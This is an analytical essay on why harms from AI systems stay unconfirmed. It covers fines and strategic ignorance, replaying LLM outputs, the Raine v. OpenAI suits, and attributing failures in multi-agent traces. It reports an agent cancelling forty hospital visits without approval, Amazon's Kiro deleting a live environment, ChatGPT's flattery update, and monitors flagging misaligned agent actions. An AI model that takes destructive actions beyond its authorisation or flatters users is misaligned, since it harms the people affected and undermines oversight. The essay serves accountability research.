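Suppose a harm costs society $100, and the regulator detects it 30% of the time if the firm has investigated but only 15% of the time if it has not. A fine of $333 gives a firm that has investigated the right incentive, because its expected fine equals the $100 harm. But a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only $50. If a repair costs $70, society would gain from it, but the firm does better by never investigating.

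Some harms are also too expensive to repair, and for these an investigation only raises the expected fine from $50 to $100. A negligence rule removes this increase by fining only firms that should have made the repair, but it still gives the firm too little reason to look for the $70 repair.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining firms more heavily if they did not investigate. Since regulators can rarely observe this directly, the fine could depend on evidence that an investigation usually leaves behind. In their example, the regulator finds a revealing document in 70% of the cases it detects at firms that investigated, and in 20% at firms that did not. The fine is eight times the harm if there is no document and much less if there is one. The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but by its own figures, the expected fine equals the harm for both kinds of firm only if the lower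 fine is one and a third times the harm.

This reverses the usual instinct to raise the fine when there is an incriminating memo. But it would require fairly accurate estimates of detection rates, which probably no regulator has yet for AI incidents.

Evidence from American states suggests that firms respond to such incentives. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. They found that keeping audit findings confidential and offering limited immunity tended to reduce pollution by encouraging self-audits, but that sweeping immunity increased it.

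### Toxic chemicals

The closest historical parallel to a confirmation trigger may be American law on toxic products. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that this law rewarded manufacturers for not studying the long-term effects of their chemicals. Victims had to produce scientific evidence that a product caused their illness, but manufacturers were best placed to do the research. A manufacturer could generally avoid liability by doing none. Testing might give its opponents evidence, and courts did not reliably protect a manufacturer even if its testing had been exemplary.

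In the model's terms, a manufacturer's own research raised q, the chance that outsiders could prove the link. Wagner concludes that "it is only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance". She reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) also reported that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals.

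These gaps fit Wagner's argument but do not prove it. Safety research is expensive, and a manufacturer that did not fear lawsuits might still skip it if customers did not ask for it. Wagner blames failures of markets and regulation as well as the liability rules.

Wagner also separates two kinds of uncertainty that courts tended to confuse. Some questions have no available answer, for example because scientists cannot ethically test a poison on people. Others remain open because nobody has paid for a reasonable study. Wagner wants manufacturers to be responsible for the basic testing that would settle this second kind. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she again argues that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know.

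By the same reasoning, the hospital's provider is responsible for the uncertainty about the missing appointments if its engineer could still have run her test.

Wagner limits her claim to latent harms, such as a cancer that appears decades after exposure. She notes that causation is usually much easier to establish when an injury follows immediately or has a distinctive cause. The parallel with AI is therefore weaker for the many incidents where the harm is immediate. It is stronger when the harm is slow or spread over many people, or when the only evidence is in the provider's logs.

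### Experiments on avoiding information

Laboratory experiments show that people avoid inconvenient facts even when no law penalises them for knowing. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), students could choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for an anonymous partner, or $5 each. In this version, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, choosers saw only their own payments of $6 or $5. There was an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped, so that taking $6 would leave the partner with $5. Choosers could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44% did not. Among all choosers whose partner's hidden payments were the same as in the original version, only 38% chose the equal split.

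The original experiment was small, with 19 choosers in the open version and 32 in the hidden one, but later studies support the general finding. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

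In these experiments, c was zero and there was no report or fine. The results fit the idea that people avoid information so they can be selfish without feeling selfish, a motive the model leaves out. A manager might therefore prefer not to know even if the company would gain from an investigation.

However, about 60% of participants did look. The experiments also involved individuals and small sums, whereas a company's decision passes through engineers, lawyers and managers with different interests. The experiments show that strategic ignorance is common human behaviour, but we cannot infer from them how often AI companies practise it.

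### Repairs, reputation and insurance

The best reason to doubt that companies will avoid investigating is that they need to fix their products. With the numbers above, the company would investigate under the confirmation trigger if B exceeded about $4.2 million. B could easily reach that figure for a provider that sells the same agent to hundreds of hospitals, because one undiagnosed fault might produce hundreds of claims and cancelled contracts.

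But B includes only the benefit of a diagnosis beyond the repairs the company can make without one. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that a firm cannot repair a harm it has not investigated. AI providers often can make repairs without investigating, as the hospital's provider did when it limited its agent's cancellations. The need for repairs is therefore a strong incentive to investigate if a fault is likely to recur and hard to block, but a weaker one if the failure is rare and a simple restriction seems to solve it.

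Reputation can encourage or discourage investigation. A company known for thorough investigations can charge more for its products, and a clean result is worth more if customers trust it. But these benefits depend on customers knowing that an incident happened and being able to judge the inquiry. Otherwise, a company that investigates and reports may look less safe than a competitor that does neither.

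Insurance can increase the pressure to investigate if an insurer requires a finding before it pays a claim or renews a policy. But it can also weaken the threat of a penalty. If F consisted of damages and an insurer paid half of them, the company would investigate only if q exceeded about 0.62, instead of 0.31. If the insurer also paid half of R, the company would still refuse to investigate at the original q of 0.1, because the left side of the condition would be −0.225. The insurer may also prefer that the link stay unproven, since it would have to pay if the link were proven.

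## Why one harmful output is hard to trace to its cause

Chatbots and other systems built on language models choose their outputs partly at random, so an investigator with good records can still be unable to establish what caused a harm. The simple model of the provider's choice did not cover this case, because it assumed that an investigation always finds the answer.

### The but-for test

Lawyers and accident investigators usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the suspected cause. The test appears in the European Commission's draft guidance.

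Suppose the provider in the hospital example also sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions. A woman on a blood thinner asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The chatbot replies that a few days should be fine, which is bad advice because taking both drugs can cause bleeding. She takes the tablets, and five days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The log contains the question and the answer, so nobody disputes what the chatbot wrote.

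The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and here "otherwise" could mean several things. Without any chatbot, she might have asked a pharmacist, or might have taken the tablets without asking anyone. With a better safety filter, she would probably have seen a warning. Even the same chatbot might have warned her if she had asked again, because its answers are partly random. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities.

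To cause the bleeding, the answer also had to influence her decision to take ibuprofen. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she took it only because of the answer and, if so, a 60% chance that she would not have bled without the drug. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

*Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem*, a white paper by Wallace and Burnett from a company that sells incident-management software, recommends starting with the but-for test. It also suggests asking whether the AI system materially contributed to the harm, for example by accelerating it or failing to prevent it. This second test suits harms with several causes, but "materially" is vague, so a company that would rather not report has plenty of room to argue that its system's contribution wasn't material.

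### Replaying the prompt

An engineer who wants to know why the chatbot gave the answer can replay the conversation.

1. She restores the model, meaning the exact version that was running at the time.
2. She restores everything the model received. This includes the patient's question, the earlier conversation, the provider's hidden instructions and any documents the system looked up.
3. She restores the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.
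4. She runs the prompt n times.
5. She counts the harmful answers, using a definition she wrote down before looking at them.

Suppose 12 of 1,000 runs produce the bad advice. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the true rate is probably between about 0.7% and 2.1%. This shows that the fault can recur without tampering, and it gives a rough estimate of how often other patients who ask the same question will get the bad advice. If the previous version gives the bad advice in only 2 of 1,000 runs, the latest update probably made the fault more common.

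The log already proves that the chatbot gave the advice, so the 1.2% is not the chance that it did. It is also not the chance that the chatbot caused the bleeding. The replay can't show whether the woman would have taken the tablets without the advice.

A replay that produces no harmful answers proves little unless it includes many runs. If the rate of harmful answers is one in a thousand, an engineer who stops after fifty runs has about a 95% chance of seeing none. Even 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 300 harmful answers if 100,000 patients asked the question. She would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 fault at least once.

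The engineer often can't complete the first two steps. The provider may have replaced the model and deleted the old version, and an outside investigator can't run a retired model unless the provider supplies it. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context users supply, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns. If the engineer replays the question on the current model without the earlier conversation, she is testing a different system.

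### Why identical settings can give different answers

Most of the variation between runs comes from the software deliberately drawing tokens at random. Engineers can remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, or by saving and reusing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Even then, the answers may differ.

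Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, with much smaller errors.

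The order in which the chips add numbers can depend on other customers' requests. Servers process many requests together in batches, and the chips may split up the additions differently for a large batch than for a small one. The patient's log would not normally record how busy the server was. Different chips and software versions can also change the order. In some models, the other requests in a batch can also affect which parts of the network process a token.

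These differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But one changed token alters the probabilities of everything after it, so "a few days should be" can continue as advice or as a warning. Engineers can write software that always adds numbers in the same order, though it usually runs more slowly. An exact replay is reliable only if the provider was using such software when the incident happened. Otherwise, the engineer can still estimate how often the fault occurs.

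### Holding the random draw fixed

A replay makes new random draws, whereas the but-for test concerns what a safer version of the chatbot would have answered on one particular occasion, with the same draws. Researchers can try to answer this question with the Gumbel-max method.

The method separates the model's probabilities from the randomness. For each possible token i, the software takes the logarithm of its probability, pᵢ, and adds a random number, gᵢ. It then picks the token with the highest total:

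log pᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1

This kind of noise makes the software pick each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. To test a safer model, the investigator keeps every gᵢ, substitutes the safer model's probabilities and checks whether the software picks a different token. If nobody saved the noise, she can instead use many simulated sets of noise that would have produced the original answer.

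Suppose the answer depended on one word, with a 30% chance of "fine" and a 70% chance of "unsafe", and the chatbot produced "fine". A safer version would reduce the chance of "fine" to 10%. It would pick "fine" only when the random noise very strongly favoured that word, which is true of a third of the draws that made the original version pick it. With the same noise, the safer version would therefore have avoided the bad answer with a probability of two-thirds. Sampling again with new noise would give 90%, because that leaves out the fact that the noise on that occasion led the original version to pick "fine".

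However, the two-thirds figure depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Other methods could produce the same 30% and 10% but a different probability for this occasion, anywhere from two-thirds to certainty, and more replays cannot narrow that range. If the server used Gumbel noise and saved it, the investigator can calculate what the safer version would have written, except where rounding might change a near tie. She still would not know what the patient would have done after reading it.

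### The probability of causation

When nobody can reconstruct an individual case, statistics from many people can help. The probability of causation is the chance that a harm which followed an exposure, here use of the AI system, would not have happened without that exposure.

Let RR, the relative risk, be the risk of harm among users divided by the risk the same people would have faced without the system. If there is no confounding, meaning that no other difference between users and the comparison group distorts this ratio, then for RR above 1:

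probability of causation ≥ (RR − 1) / RR

The two sides are equal if the system never prevents the harm.

Suppose 3 in every 100,000 users suffer a serious harm in a year, and 2 in every 100,000 would have suffered it without the system. RR is 1.5, so the formula gives 0.5 / 1.5, or one-third. Among 3 million users, there are 90 cases, and there would have been 60 without the system. If the system never prevents the harm, it caused 30 of the 90.

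Nobody can tell which 30 cases the system caused. If the files contain nothing to distinguish the cases, each has a one-third chance of being due to the system, so none passes a test of "more likely than not". A company that applies this test honestly to each case will confirm none, although its product harmed 30 people. A typical case would pass only if the relative risk (RR) were above 2.

If the system also protects some people, the formula understates its role. Suppose it prevented 20 of the 60 cases that would have happened without it. Then only 40 of the 90 observed cases would have happened anyway, so the system caused the other 50, or 56%. A company that defends its product by pointing to the people it has helped may therefore be strengthening the case that the product caused the remaining harms. But the totals are the same whether or not the system prevented any cases, so these statistics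 alone cannot show whether it did.

The comparison is also difficult to make because people who ask a chatbot about suicide may already be at higher risk than those who don't, which could exaggerate the chatbot's effect. An increase from 60 cases to 90 is unlikely to be chance, but a provider with 100,000 users would be comparing 2 cases with 3, a difference that could easily be chance. An individual's records can also move the probability that the chatbot was the cause well above or below one-third, so lawsuits concentrate on those records.

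### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the chatbot's defective design and OpenAI's failure to warn of its dangers were each a "substantial factor" in his death. In California, a substantial factor need not be the only cause, but it generally must be one without which the harm would not have occurred.

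The parents compare what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had been safer, not if there had been no chatbots. They allege that OpenAI replaced a rule that made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, and in February 2025 removed the subject from its list of prohibited content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The parents also argue that proper warnings would have allowed them to monitor or prevent his use.

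The complaint calls the death the predictable result of design choices, "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case." If that is right, the randomness of any one answer matters much less. A pattern of bad answers across thousands of chats probably reflects how the system works, even though any single one may be due to chance.

In its reply, filed in November 2025, OpenAI states that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI says Adam told the chatbot that he had had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. It also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to OpenAI, he also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025).

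OpenAI also argues, as quoted by TechSpot, that Adam Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* describes the company as sceptical in the filing that anyone can attribute the death to a "cause" at all. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively.

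Neither side's evidence settles the but-for question. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts show that he was already at risk, but not that he would have died that April without ChatGPT. The 100 referrals matter less if the same chatbot also encouraged him, as his parents allege. His use rose after February, but that does not show that the policy change caused the increase, because a teenager whose condition was worsening might have turned to the chatbot more often anyway. A replay could estimate how often the old model would have given the same answers, but not how he would have responded to different ones.

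### The later lawsuits

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological injuries, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the California cases to be coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, including the Raines'. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

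In one of the newer suits, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her seizure medicine and hide this from her doctors. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that her daily dose fell from 400 milligrams to zero. Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026) reports that the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. As in the case of the woman who took ibuprofen, the parents need to show both that ChatGPT changed their daughter's decision and that stopping the medicine led to her death. The second is medically plausible, but people who take their medicine also die this way.

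In other cases, another person's violence is also a cause of the harm. In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers the motion). OpenAI could win on foresight and duty without a court deciding whether ChatGPT influenced the gunman.

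Eight state attorneys general took a different approach in October 2026, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). That charge probably depends less on proving what caused any particular death.

No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco at the start of December 2026. If a law required companies to report only confirmed harms, OpenAI could still argue, more than a year and a half after Adam Raine's death, that it did not have to report it.

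### When nobody can confirm the cause

An honest investigator may therefore never satisfy a confirmation trigger. In the ibuprofen case, she could recover the log, run the prompt 30,000 times, interview the patient and still estimate a 42% chance that the output caused the harm. She would then have to report the cause as undetermined, which a company that never investigated might also report.

A dishonest company's investigation can also look much like hers. The company can stop after fifty runs, or test the current model because the old one is gone. It can accept that the advice was wrong but insist on proof that the patient relied on it. Engineers could defend each choice on grounds of cost or caution, but each makes confirmation less likely.

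A suspicion trigger works better under this uncertainty, because a one-third or 42% chance would arguably meet the looser of the two standards in the Commission's draft. Regulators could also ask for totals across all users, which would show that there were 30 extra cases without anyone having to identify which cases they were.

Changing the trigger does not make the cause easier to find, though. In the earlier model, a company under an event trigger investigated because the expected benefit of a diagnosis, $0.3 million, exceeded the $0.2 million cost. If an investigation into a real fault finds it only half the time, the expected benefit falls to $0.15 million and the company no longer investigates. It would investigate only if the chance of finding a real fault exceeded two-thirds. The regulator would still receive a report of the bleeding, but probably without an explanation. The cause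 is even harder to find when an AI agent takes dozens of steps before the harm occurs.

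## Why failures of AI agents are harder still to attribute

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, often with outside tools and other agents, so harm can result from several small mistakes by different organisations. Each organisation can then truthfully point to another's mistake and leave its own unconfirmed.

Investigators start from the trace, the step-by-step record of one run. A full trace shows which agent acted at each step, what it received, what it produced and what its tools returned. In the hospital example, the provider's logs showed a batch of cancellations but did not identify the visits. Suppose instead that a full trace exists, and that the provider's product consists of three agents working together.

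### Six steps to forty cancelled visits

1. On Thursday evening, a clerk types "Clear the duplicate follow-ups." She means visits that someone entered twice.
2. A planning agent accepts the request without asking what counts as a duplicate, and sends a search agent to find the hospital's rule.
3. The search agent returns the hospital's scheduling guide, which allows each patient one follow-up per department. The guide is two years old. The hospital has since added extra visits, such as dose checks for patients on blood thinners, but nobody has updated the guide.
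4. The planning agent finds forty patients with two follow-ups and infers that the second is a duplicate, although the two bookings give different reasons for the visit.
5. A booking agent sends forty cancellations. The calendar firm's default settings let it cancel any visit without approval.
6. The calendar accepts the commands, and the booking agent reports that it has cleared forty duplicates. The man on the blood thinner misses his dose check.

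The harm depended on the ambiguous instruction, the stale guide, the wrong inference and the overly broad permission. The dose check would have stayed in the calendar if the clerk had written "visits entered twice", if the guide had been current, if the planning agent had compared the reasons for the visits, or if the calendar had required a person to approve the cancellations.

Each party can therefore defend itself with true statements. The provider can say that the hospital gave the agents a vague instruction and an obsolete rule. The hospital can reply that the agent guessed when it should have asked, and that the calendar firm's default settings were careless. The calendar firm can say that its software carried out valid commands from an authorised user. If the provider bought its language model from another company, that company can say that the provider told the agents to finish tasks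 without asking questions.

Under the but-for test, none of the other three contributions clears the provider, because the visits would have survived without its agent's inference. But they would also have survived without any one of the other three, so a company that wants to name a single cause can choose one that somebody else contributed. The European Commission's draft guidance gives the company more reason to choose a user's error, because it excludes incidents due to such errors.

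Replaying the run is also harder than replaying a chatbot's answer. Suppose the planning agent asks the clerk what she means in half of all reruns, and makes the wrong inference in a fifth of the rest. The agent then cancels the visits in only 10% of reruns, so an engineer who tries five times has a 59% chance of never seeing the error. The engineer also needs copies of the calendar and the guide as they were on Thursday. If the hospital has since corrected the guide, the fault may never reappear.

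### How often people and models find the decisive step

Developers face a similar problem when a team of agents merely gets an answer wrong, and researchers have measured how well people and language models solve it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web. Three experts recorded which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step.

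The experts looked for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The definition assumes that the later steps go right after the correction. Without that assumption, a run with two separate fatal mistakes would have no decisive error. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

This took the experts about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did much worse. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. Its best result for finding the right step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake. On the longest logs, of about 90 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

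Results had improved considerably by October 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-4o but had it trace information backwards from the failure. The method selects up to four suspect steps and has the model judge whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompted newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table's first row gives the best score on each measure from the three basic methods that Zhang and colleagues tried with GPT-4o. The second row gives the tracing method's scores, and the third gives the best score by any of the newer models. Short runs average about nine steps and long ones about 29.

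| Study | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 54.3% | 25.5% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o with tracing | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, newer models | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The figures in the last row appear to come from only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so 39.3% would be 11 of the 28 long runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested o1, an OpenAI model built to reason before it answers, which found the right step in 13.8% of the long runs. The gain since 2025 is unlikely to be chance, even compared with o1's result. An investigator who relied on the best of the newer models would still pick the wrong step in about half of the short runs and six in ten of the long ones.

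Some of those wrong answers may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts review 289 runs and independently mark every step they thought had contributed to a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept one that starts by writing code. The paper concludes that many failures have several plausible causes, and that earlier tests made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. The figures fit that view, although experts can also disagree because one is stricter or has missed something.

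Which step gets the blame also depends on the rule. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a later agent, rather than the earliest mistake, if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. In the hospital's trace, the Who&When rule would probably pick the planning agent in step 2 or step 4. Chen and Wang's rule would pick step 5 if the booking agent was supposed to check the list before cancelling anything.

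Ambiguity does not explain all of the models' errors. *ATBench* (2026) tests whether models can diagnose unsafe behaviour by agents, which resembles an incident more than a wrong answer does. On a sample of 50 unsafe runs, three people working separately chose the benchmark's final label for the type of failure 67.3% of the time on average. The best model tested scored 16.5% on the full test.

A real incident is harder to attribute than these tests in one respect, because the cause may be something other than an agent, such as the clerk's wording or the calendar firm's settings. In Who&When it is always one of the agents. But Zhang and colleagues found that models were better at attributing failures in total than one at a time. Across all the long runs, each of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A provider with hundreds of failed runs could therefore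 learn which part of its product to repair without determining what caused any one of them.

### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data and training methods, its standing instructions (the system prompt), and its scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
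- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear task, a faulty or over-powerful tool, or bad information.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The term describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and system and contextual factors help to explain them. In the hospital case, the instruction, the guide and the permission are contextual factors, and the agent's inference is an error of understanding. A system factor may also have contributed to that error, if the provider's training rewarded agents for finishing tasks without asking questions.

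System factors can be unclear even to the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led ChatGPT to flatter its users. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI later wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

To find these causes, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about its tools. No single party has all of these. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes between the agent's builder, the company that uses it and the supplier of the underlying model, and the suppliers of its tools are a fourth party.

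| Holder | Records it would usually have | What they could settle in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the agent | Prompts, documents the agents read, their written reasoning and commands; system prompt, scaffolding code and change logs | Why the planning agent counted the second visits as duplicates |
| Model supplier, if separate | Model versions and training records | Whether a change to the model made such guesses more common |
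| Deployer (the hospital) | The clerk's account, the guide's history, the access it granted, the calendar's edit history and the patient's chart | What the clerk meant, when the guide went out of date, and who was harmed |
| Tool supplier (the calendar firm) | Software version, default settings, server logs and error messages | Whether the agent's commands removed the visits, and why nothing stopped them |

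Chen and colleagues measured how much an incomplete record matters, using 220 failed runs with full traces. Their best method that did not rerun the system found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with the full trace, but 17% of the time with only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or the description of the system. Rerunning the system to test suspect steps raised accuracy from 30% to 33%, a smaller effect than removing the records had. They also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

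AI developers also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some customers. If a patient who missed a dose check bled six weeks later, a 30-day log would be gone. The calendar might still show that the agent cancelled the visit, but not which guide it had read or how it had reasoned. Running the agent again would produce new reasoning and perhaps a different result.

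Privacy is a good reason to delete medical conversations, so a short retention period is not evidence of strategic ignorance. Under a confirmation trigger, however, it has the same effect as strategic ignorance, without anyone at the company making a decision about a particular incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and storing logs longer for riskier uses such as financial decisions. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, so even a complete log can be misleading.

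### Whose agent acted

All of this assumes that the investigator knows which agent to ask about. If the booking agent used the clerk's login, the calendar's edit history would list the clerk as the person who cancelled forty visits on Thursday night. The hospital might reprimand her and never call the provider. The problem is worse for outsiders. For example, the owner of a website that one of OpenAI's agents has entered may see only an unfamiliar visitor.

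An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests that lets the recipient identify the agent and its operator. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record similar identifiers in their own logs for the user, the session and the model or component, along with timestamps. They also recommend recording how the agent got access to a tool, for example through the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account the agent created itself.

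If the calendar stored such a label with every change, the hospital could match the forty cancellations to one session in the provider's logs within minutes. The provider could no longer plausibly say that a clerk might have deleted the visits by hand. Under an event trigger, the label could also establish that the agent was in use at the time. But the label would not show why the agent cancelled the visits, and it helps only if the agent's operator attaches it honestly and the tool's supplier keeps it.

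### Amazon's outages

A public dispute in early 2026 followed the same pattern as the hospital's trace. The Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had been involved in outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to GeekWire, a technology news site that covered both sides, the newspaper cited four people familiar with a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment." Several employees said it was the second recent disruption to involve AI tools.

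Amazon replied publicly the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a role (a set of permissions) had been set up incorrectly, and that the same mistake could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. According to Amazon, the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including compulsory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

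Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so that part of the dispute was at least partly about which Amazon business had the problem.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. In its statement, Amazon did not say whether Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources did not deny that the permissions were too broad. If both are accurate, the outage required both the agent's decision and the engineers' mistake, so "user error" is true but incomplete. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

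Amazon's comparison with other tools deserves some weight. If an engineer with the same permissions would have been just as likely to delete the environment, the agent did not raise the risk, and fixing the permissions was the right repair. But Amazon published no figures or trace to show that people and agents are equally likely to make such choices. The newspaper's account relies on anonymous sources. Outsiders can't settle the matter without records held by Amazon, which also sells Kiro.

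A second dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Yet Amazon also said of this incident that "the cause was unrelated to AI" (Fortune, 2026), and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

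By Amazon's account, the incident combined an outdated document, a wrong inference by an AI tool, a person who acted on that inference and systems that failed to contain the damage. Amazon could describe all four and still name only the person and the systems as the cause. The deleted reference is harder to judge, because an editor may have removed it for lack of evidence or because it was accurate but unwelcome.

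## How an incident stays unconfirmed inside an AI company

A company can fail to reach a finding without anyone deciding to avoid one. Its logs may expire, employees who hold different clues may never compare them, or a lawyer may ask investigators not to write down a conclusion. All of these things also happen for good reasons.

### Logs that no longer exist

Privacy often explains why a company has deleted its logs or does not search them. OpenAI, for example, uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, which may mean the chatbot did something wrong. It searches only the conversations of users who let it use their data to improve its models. The search therefore misses harm to users who refused, but that gap results from their own choice.

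Deleting logs on a schedule looks innocent if the company set the schedule before the incident and applies it to every customer, but it is harder to excuse after a hospital has told the company about an injury. American companies generally have to keep relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and officials can press them to do so. Fifteen states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be preserved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But nobody makes such a demand when a harm hasn't been connected to the product, so the company deletes those logs on schedule.

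### Clues in different departments

In the hospital example, the provider's support staff might receive the complaint about missing visits while its engineers receive an automated warning about a batch of cancellations. Support helps the hospital restore the visits and closes the ticket. The engineers don't know of anyone the cancellations harmed, so they move on to the next warning.

Most warnings need no more than that. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review. A flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions.

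Engineers leave many flags unresolved because most may be false alarms. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks and makes a harmful mistake in 100 of them. A monitor flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 1% of the other tasks, which is 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, point to a real mistake.

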